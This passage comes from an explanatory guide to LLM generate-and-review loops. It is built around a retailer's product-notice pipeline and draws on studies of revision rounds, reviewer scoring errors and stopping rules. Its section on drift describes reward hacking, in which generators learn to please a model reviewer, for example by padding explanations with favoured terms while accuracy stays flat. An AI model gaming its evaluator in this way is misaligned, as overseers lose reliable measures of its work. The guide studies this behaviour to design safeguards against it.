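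GPT-5 scored these revisions and had also written the training examples, so it may have favoured revisions that resembled its own. It judged each revision only on the criterion that had prompted it, and would not have counted damage to another requirement. The answers ranged from very poor to excellent by design, so they had far more room for improvement than a good generator's outputs would. An "improved" answer could still be bad, since a rise from two to three points out of five counted. These shares are therefore not fix and break rates. If 95% of notices were already good and a loop did break 6.7% of them, even fixing every bad notice would not make up for the damage.

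The comparison between training methods is more useful. A version trained to give both a reason and a suggested edit improved 73.5% of answers. This fell to 60.5% without the reason, 61.6% without the suggestion, and 62.4% with training only on rewriting. In the IFEval experiment, sending the generator only a score from 1 to 5 gained 3.6 points, while sending no critique gained 5.9.

If the reviewer is much stronger than the generator, it may be better for the reviewer to write the output itself. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, found that GPT-4o mini answered 33.3% of difficult science questions correctly, and that the score rose to 87.4% when Gemini Flash revised its answers. But Gemini Flash scored 89.9% without seeing the drafts. On programming problems, the stronger models did better when they revised an empty code outline than when they revised the weaker model's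 program.

### Limiting the damage

The retailer can reduce unnecessary revision by filtering the complaints before the generator sees them. *ExeCRE* (2026) describes a code-repair system that discards tests it rates as unreliable. The system triggered corrections on far fewer correct programs than two other methods, and accuracy did not fall in the early rounds with GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The retailer's program can likewise discard any complaint that fails its quotation check.

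Asking the same model to check itself several times is less promising. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) tested sending an answer back for revision if any, most or all of several self-checks found it wrong. Rules that missed fewer errors also flagged more correct answers as wrong, and revision still broke more answers than it fixed.

For each complaint that passes the filter, the program should ask the generator to edit only the cited passage. In the kettle notice, the generator would return a new sentence about the lid, and the program would insert it and leave the other sentences unchanged. This should prevent many of the side effects seen on IFEval, although Kumar and colleagues did not test it. A local edit can still push the notice over 100 words or contradict another sentence.

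The program therefore has to check every requirement again, including those the first draft met. Reitich found that when Llama 3.2 revised 357 programs that had passed their tests, it broke 28 of them. It broke 100 when it also saw material written by another model.

The revised notice should replace the old draft only if it passes all these checks. *CyberCorrect* (2026) describes a correction system that can return to an earlier answer. The system made answers worse in 8.2% of cases, compared with 22.7% for simple retries, though it also differed from them in other ways. If the retailer's revised notice fails, a person starts from the original notice and the complaint. The old draft is kept but not published, since the reviewer has already rejected it.

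This estimate of the second check's effect uses the same figures as before. The generator writes 1,000 notices, 800 of them good. The reviewer passes 95% of good notices and 30% of bad ones, and the generator fixes 60% of the bad notices it gets back and breaks 30% of the good ones. If the retailer publishes every revision unchecked, it releases 872 good notices and 128 bad ones. If the reviewer checks the revisions with the same error rates, the retailer releases about 866 good notices and 80 bad ones, and about 53 go to a person.

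About 84% of the revisions that pass are good. With the costs used earlier, this is above the 80% needed to justify publishing them instead of withholding them, but below the 92% needed to justify skipping a person who charges £2. Sending all the rejected drafts straight to that person would therefore be worth more than the repair loop, at £3,140 compared with about £2,880.

A second check by the same reviewer can also approve an error that its first check introduced. If the reviewer misreads the data sheet and objects to a correct capacity of 1.7 litres, the generator may change it to 1.5 and the reviewer may then pass the notice. This is another reason to have people label a sample of final notices. Kumar and colleagues likewise recommend verifying repairs outside the loop.

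The retailer can use the same labels to estimate the fix and break rates for its own products, and switch revision off where it expects accuracy to fall. Reitich tested such a rule on the arithmetic problems that Llama 3.2 had worked on with Mistral's help. The rule turned off the help at every difficulty level, which kept accuracy at 84.9% instead of 64.9%.

With a strong generator, showing that revision is safe takes a fairly large sample. If the loop breaks none of 60 good notices, the true break rate could still plausibly be as high as 5%. At 95% adherence, that would almost cancel the gain from fixing every bad notice.

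## How many rounds to run and which draft to keep

If the revised kettle notice fails its second check, the retailer's program can pass it to a person or ask the generator to try again. After several rounds, the program would have several drafts and need a rule for choosing one. On IFEval, every extra round of blind review lowered the share of constraints met, but many of the critiques were wrong. Experiments with correct feedback show how much extra rounds can achieve without reviewer errors.

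### When every critique is correct

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, replaced the reviewer with a program. Each of 19 models wrote a text, the program listed every requirement the text violated, and the model revised it. They repeated this until a draft met all the requirements or the model had made eight revisions. The same program determined whether a draft had succeeded, so the feedback was always complete and correct.

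Each model attempted three kinds of cases, 480 of each. Exact-length cases required a text with a set number of words, from 10 to 500, that included several specified words or phrases. The program's feedback in these cases gave the number of words to add or delete. Lexical cases required certain words, often in a fixed position or at the end of a sentence. Compositional cases required a fixed number of sentences and either banned certain words or limited the length of each sentence.

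Averaged over the three kinds, final success rates ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%. Size was a poor predictor of success among the other models, since Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8%, slightly more than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. The table shows the percentage of exact-length cases in which selected models had succeeded after each number of revisions.

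| Model | First draft | 1 revision | 2 revisions | 4 revisions | 8 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 32.4 | 63.0 | 96.0 | 99.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 42.4 | 71.8 | 90.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 12.5 | 25.8 | 56.5 | 79.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.8 | 9.0 | 19.8 | 42.2 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3 | 5.2 | 9.4 | 14.0 | 15.6 |

The benefit of further revisions depended on the model and the requirement. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always finishes the task, but it would have looked unreliable with a limit of two revisions. Qwen3 14B gained almost nothing after the fourth revision. In lexical cases, GLM-5.2 had reached 57.3% after four revisions and gained only 1.5 points from the next four. In compositional cases, 96.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's first drafts were already correct.

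To set a limit on rounds, the retailer needs to know how likely the next revision is to fix a draft that has failed so far. In the exact-length cases, GPT-5.6 Sol's first revision had a 29% chance of doing so, and its fourth had a 75% chance. For Qwen3 14B, the chance was 3% for the first revision and 0.5% for the fifth. If a revision costs 2p and a fixed draft saves the £2 that a person would charge, another round is worthwhile when the chance is above 1%. This holds only when a checker decides whether a draft passes, because a checker never accepts a bad draft.

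The large differences between models came from their revisions rather than their first drafts. In 240 exact-length cases, Jiang and colleagues had different models revise the same drafts. When revising Qwen3 14B's drafts, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 84.6% of the time and Qwen3 14B succeeded 15.8% of the time. Llama had the higher success rate in all six such comparisons, by 42 to 77 percentage points. A retailer could therefore have one model write its notices and another revise them.

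Another test showed how models misapply a correct instruction. The researchers kept the text fixed and varied only the number of words to add or remove. Qwen3 32B could remove too many words when shortening a text and add too few when lengthening one. Qwen3 30B-A3B's typical edit left the word count unchanged for every request from removing 10 words to adding 20.

### Failed runs repeat themselves

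Most failed runs repeated, character for character, a draft the program had already rejected. This happened in 84.8% of failed exact-length runs, 78.7% of failed lexical runs and 90.2% of failed compositional runs. About half of the failed exact-length and lexical runs, and 71% of the failed compositional runs, ended with three identical drafts in a row.

A repeated draft is a strong sign that a run will fail. Jiang and colleagues examined 6,274 exact-length runs that had not succeeded after four revisions. After adjusting for the model and the size of the remaining error, they found that the odds of success in the next four revisions were about 95% lower when all drafts were repeats than when none were. This is a correlation, so whatever was blocking the run may also have caused the repetition.

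The models may have repeated themselves because the conversation still contained all the earlier drafts. The researchers restarted stuck runs from the same draft and the same list of violations, but without the earlier messages. Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B became 42 and 49 percentage points more likely to write something new at the next step, but their final success rates rose by only 11 and 5 points, to 21.7% and 8.3%. With some other models and tasks, removing the conversation made repetition more likely.

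More rounds rarely helped either. When the researchers extended 144 selected failed runs to as many as 32 revisions, only 12 succeeded, ten of them with Llama 3.1 8B. Once a draft repeats, the program should stop using the same model. It could switch to another, although the experiment compared models from the first draft onward and did not test switching after a run got stuck.

### Correct feedback on harder problems

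An instruction to delete four words is easier to follow than an explanation of a mistake in a proof. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested feedback that explains mistakes. GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer, and the full solution when available, and explained another model's mistakes to it without revealing the answer. That model had up to ten attempts at each problem. Only wrong answers went back for revision, so accuracy could not fall.

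Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds, then more slowly. Even the best models stayed below the accuracy they would have reached by acting on all the feedback, by 15% to 25% on the competition problems of AIME 2024 and by 3% to 8% on GPQA.

OpenAI's o4-mini then classified the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 still got wrong at the end. Depending on the test, it attributed 63% to 100% of them to Claude's failure to use clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback. Its labels matched human annotators' labels 96% of the time. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept choosing the same one or two wrong options. Generating 25 new answers and discarding any already tried raised accuracy, but not to the target.

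Explanations helped much more than a bare verdict. Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems with explanations, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answers were wrong. All these models date from early 2025 or before. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that the strongest current models follow precise corrections far more reliably, at least when a program can count the errors.

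*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested longer answers. It gave 34 models 1,000 problems in law, mathematics, the humanities and other fields, each with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions. Each model answered, then revised its answer up to four times. The table shows the percentage of answers that met every checklist item.

| Model | Feedback before each revision | First answer | Second | Third | Fifth |
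|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 29.5 | 30.7 | 31.1 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The whole checklist | 29.5 | 70.7 | 72.8 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The items it failed | 29.5 | 76.4 | 87.9 | 94.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | None | 18.7 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | The items it failed | 18.7 | 81.7 | 94.3 | 98.4 |

Most of Gemini's gain in the first revision came from being given the requirements. Its score rose 41 points when it was given the whole checklist without the failed items marked, compared with 47 when it was given only the failed items. The retailer's generator already has all five requirements, so it has less to gain from a first round of review. Identifying the failures mattered more in later rounds, when Gemini improved by another 18 points with that feedback and by 5 without it.

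When the researchers showed models only half of each checklist, the models fixed those items but made little progress on the rest. If a reviewer misses the dishwasher claim, the generator can't be relied on to find it while correcting something else.

The highest scores may be inflated, because GPT-4.1 both decided which items an answer had failed and graded the final version. If GPT-4.1 misread an item, the answering model could revise its answer to fit the misreading and receive credit. The researchers also wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, so a failed item may have revealed part of the solution.

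Feedback seems less necessary for larger models. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model resolved 70% of naturally occurring problems in responses when it had no feedback and 89% when it did. A small model resolved 26% without feedback and 53% with it. Every response in that test had a problem, so the figures don't show how often revising without feedback would make a good response worse.

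The generator is also bad at deciding when to stop. In *RefineBench*, models that received no feedback could choose when to finish. They usually stopped around the third or fourth turn, although even the best model had met the full checklist on fewer than a third of the problems.

### Choosing a draft by its score

The program could run a fixed number of rounds and publish the draft the reviewer scored highest, instead of the first draft that passes. Kim (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* by having a model convert pictures of tables into HTML, the code used for web pages. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote a first version, then reviewed and revised it seven times. Each review gave a score from 0 to 100 and a list of errors.

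Kim compared all eight drafts with the correct table, scoring their similarity from 0 to 1. The test covered 476 financial tables from FinTabNet and 272 tables from OmniDocBench, which includes textbooks, newspapers and academic papers. The figures below are average changes from the first draft.

| Draft kept | FinTabNet | OmniDocBench |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 |
| Last | −0.020 | +0.002 |
| Random choice from the eight | −0.014 | +0.003 |
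| Highest score, earliest if tied | −0.006 | +0.007 |
| Closest to the correct table | +0.019 | +0.026 |

The loop produced some better drafts, but the reviewer's scores could not reliably identify them. None of the score-based rules Kim tried improved on the first draft in both collections. When GPT and Claude models rescored smaller samples of the FinTabNet drafts, they also chose drafts that were worse on average than the first.

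Tied scores were part of the problem. On FinTabNet, the reviewer gave equal scores to 49% of pairs of different drafts, and to 42% of pairs whose true similarity differed by at least 0.05. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, illustrates the effect with four drafts whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the reviewer gives all four the same score, the program has to choose at random, and the average quality of its choice is 0.74. The reviewer may still look accurate across a dataset, because its scores can separate easy prompts from hard ones without separating drafts for the same prompt.

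In one of Landesberg's tests, choosing drafts by score achieved only 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought, while comparing them in pairs achieved 61%. In Kim's test, pairwise comparison did no better than random choice.

Kim also tried replacing the current draft only when a later one scored higher by a set margin. On FinTabNet, no margin produced a gain, and the widest ones avoided harm only by rejecting every revision. On OmniDocBench, a 20-point margin raised average similarity by 0.012, but Kim chose that margin after seeing the results. Stopping at the first draft in which the reviewer found no errors lowered similarity on FinTabNet by 0.016.

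On 99 FinTabNet tables, a loop that asked for improvements without giving any critique lost just as much on average as one with critiques, so the critiques themselves did not cause the loss. Kim then added an instruction to keep the table's structure unless the picture clearly showed it was wrong. In the loop without critiques, this cut the share of FinTabNet tables that lost more than 0.10 from 3.6% to 0.8%. The instruction did not raise average quality, but the result supports asking for small edits and leaving the rest of a draft alone.

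Some of the losses may not matter to a reader. In one example, the first draft placed a section label in an ordinary cell, as the answer key did. The reviewer objected, and the generator turned the label into a heading across the table. The size of the average loss is uncertain because the loss did not recur when Kim later reran the loop without critiques. In a small test with other generators, the loop helped one whose first drafts were poor and hurt one whose first drafts were good.

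Scores can be more useful for choosing among independent drafts. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), choosing the highest-scoring of four separate answers raised the average grade by 7.8 points over a single answer, and choosing from 40 raised it by 17.2. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, assigned the grades, and one of the two reviewers was a smaller model from the same family, so shared preferences may account for some of the gain. Separate answers probably differ more than successive revisions do, which gives the reviewer larger differences to detect. Weaver also chose among independent answers.

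### Why the winning score is too high

A high score can also be luck. Suppose the retailer tries eight versions of its pipeline, all with a true adherence rate of 80%, and tests each on 16 different notices. The best of the eight will score about 93% on average, even though it is no better than the others. With 256 notices for each version, the best will score about 84%.

The same thing happens when a program picks the highest-scoring draft and the reviewer's scores vary from call to call. The program then picks a draft partly because it happened to get a generous score. Kim's reviewer scored each draft three times, and the three scores matched only 69% of the time.

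Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in loops that improve a model's instructions. In each round, the model writes four new versions of its instructions. A program scores them on a small set of questions with known answers and keeps the best version if it beats the current one. The set stays the same from round to round. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection.

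They ran the loop with Qwen3.5-4B, starting from instructions that already worked well. The tasks were classifying questions by the type of answer expected, such as a person or a place (TREC), and sorting bank customers' queries (Banking77). The figures are changes in percentage points.

| Questions used for selection | Task | Apparent gain | Gain on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 |
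| 16 | Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| 256 | TREC | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| 256 | Banking77 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

Each row averages only four runs, and the planned comparison between small and large sets was not statistically significant. Hu and Tang also planned a larger experiment in advance, using older Qwen models, and its results support the pattern. The final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. All the scores came from an answer key, so reviewer bias can't explain the gap.

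Hu and Tang tried two stricter rules for accepting a change. One required a statistically significant improvement, and the other required choosing a version on half the questions and confirming it on the other half. Neither did better over whole runs than keeping the highest scorer. Scoring the first and current instructions again on 64 unused questions was more useful. This removed the average bias, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

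The retailer can use the same method after choosing a prompt or a number of rounds. With notices from 64 unused data sheets, it could detect that a large apparent gain was not real, but it would need several hundred to confirm a real gain of a few points.

### Drift toward the reviewer's approval

Larger samples reduce the effect of luck, but they don't remove a reviewer's consistent mistakes. Over several rounds, a generator may learn to produce what the reviewer wrongly approves instead of what meets the standard. The output's score then rises without the improvement it was meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking.

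Pan, He and colleagues (2024) observed it in essay editing in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. In each of five rounds, one instance of GPT-3.5 scored and criticised an essay, and another revised it. Three people also scored each version using the same scoring guide, without seeing the earlier versions or critiques.

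The model's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human scores stopped rising after one round or later fell.

The shared conversation was part of the cause. When the same model scored the essays without seeing the earlier rounds, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between model and human scores was clear when the writer and the reviewer saw the same number of earlier rounds, and became statistically insignificant when one saw more rounds than the other. GPT-4's scores drifted less than GPT-3.5's.

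These models are old, but the finding supports starting a new session for every review. But a new session can't remove a preference that the reviewer has in every session. In 2026, VeriPhy's scores for its revised videos rose, while a separate rater's scores barely changed.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports similar drift in working systems that rewrite prompts for tasks such as contract review. One rewritten prompt made the agent fill its explanations with terms the reviewer favoured. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent found defects no more accurately than before.

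In another case, a rewrite accidentally deleted the scoring guide from the reviewer's prompt. The reviewer's replies no longer contained scores, so the program filled in a 3 out of 5 for each. These default scores happened to be closer to the human scores than the reviewer's real scores had been, so the program adopted the broken prompt as an improvement. The retailer's program should treat a verdict it can't read as missing and never replace it with a default.

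Wahi's later system ran automatic checks on each proposed change before a model reviewed it, and the model could not overrule them. The program then measured the result and restored the previous prompt if performance had fallen. In about 50 rounds, it reversed six changes that the model had approved, including one that cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. This shows that a reviewer can approve a very damaging change, but the field report can't show how often that happens because it is based on single runs, mostly with fewer than 20 test cases.

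The system allowed three attempts after a rejection. Wahi points out that every rejection also gives the writer more information about what this reviewer will accept, so a draft that passes on the third attempt may be better only at satisfying the reviewer. This is a reason to limit the number of rounds even when they cost almost nothing.

### When to stop

When a checker tests every requirement, the program can stop at the first draft that passes, and the only drawback of extra rounds is their cost. With a model reviewer, each round is also another chance for the reviewer to approve a bad draft.

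In the earlier example, the reviewer rejects 180 of 1,000 first drafts. After one revision it accepts 127 of these, of which 106 are good, and still rejects 53. If a second revision works as well as the first, the reviewer accepts 37 more, of which 31 are good. But the generator has already failed twice to produce an acceptable notice for these products, so it will probably fix fewer. If it fixes 20% of the bad ones instead of 60%, the reviewer accepts about 25, of which only 13 are good. That is about half, far below the 80% needed to justify publishing them.

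To set the limit, the retailer can run several rounds on held-out data sheets and have people label the drafts before and after each one. It should stop at the last round in which fixes clearly outnumber breakages. If a second round fixes 12 notices and breaks 5, luck alone would produce a split at least that uneven in about one in seven experiments, so the retailer should collect more labels or stop after the first round. It should also label the notices that the reviewer accepts in each round, because a round can fix more notices than it breaks and still release too many bad ones.

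Some systems stop when the text stops changing. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) describes a rule based on how much the meaning changes between consecutive drafts, whether the reviewer approves, and a fixed maximum number of rounds. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) found that repeated rewriting soon produces only small changes, and also suggests stopping once the changes stay below a threshold.

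Such a rule saves money, but it doesn't test whether the draft is good. Jiang and colleagues' failed runs often settled on a text that still violated the requirements. Small changes can also be important. Correcting a three-year warranty to two years barely alters the overall meaning of a notice, so a program that stopped at the first small change might stop just as the generator was fixing its last error. Checking whether a draft exactly matches an earlier rejected one is a safer way to detect a stuck loop.

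The following rules suit the retailer's pipeline.

| Event | What the program does |
|---|---|
| A draft passes every checker and the reviewer | Publishes it and stops |
| A draft is identical to an earlier rejected one | Stops the loop and passes the notice to a person |
| The loop reaches the limit set on held-out data | Stops and passes the notice to a person |
| The reviewer's verdict is missing or unreadable | Repeats the call once, then passes the notice to a person |
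| An optional edit to a verified notice fails a check | Restores the last verified draft |

The last rule applies when the retailer wants to improve a notice that already meets the standard, perhaps by making it easier to read. The program should keep the verified draft until the new one has passed every check. If no draft has passed, the program has no safe version to restore. Even the highest-scoring rejected draft isn't safe, because its score may reflect luck or the reviewer's preferences.

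If no person is available, the remaining budget may be better spent on a fresh draft than on another revision. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* tested up to five rounds of a model revising its own answers, found that the benefit levelled off immediately, and recommends independent samples or outside verification instead. A fresh draft carries the risk described earlier for resampling, because the products still in the queue include the ones on which the generator always fails.

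The limit can also differ between requirements. The program can allow several revisions to correct the word count, which a checker verifies, but only one to fix an unsupported claim, which the reviewer has to judge.
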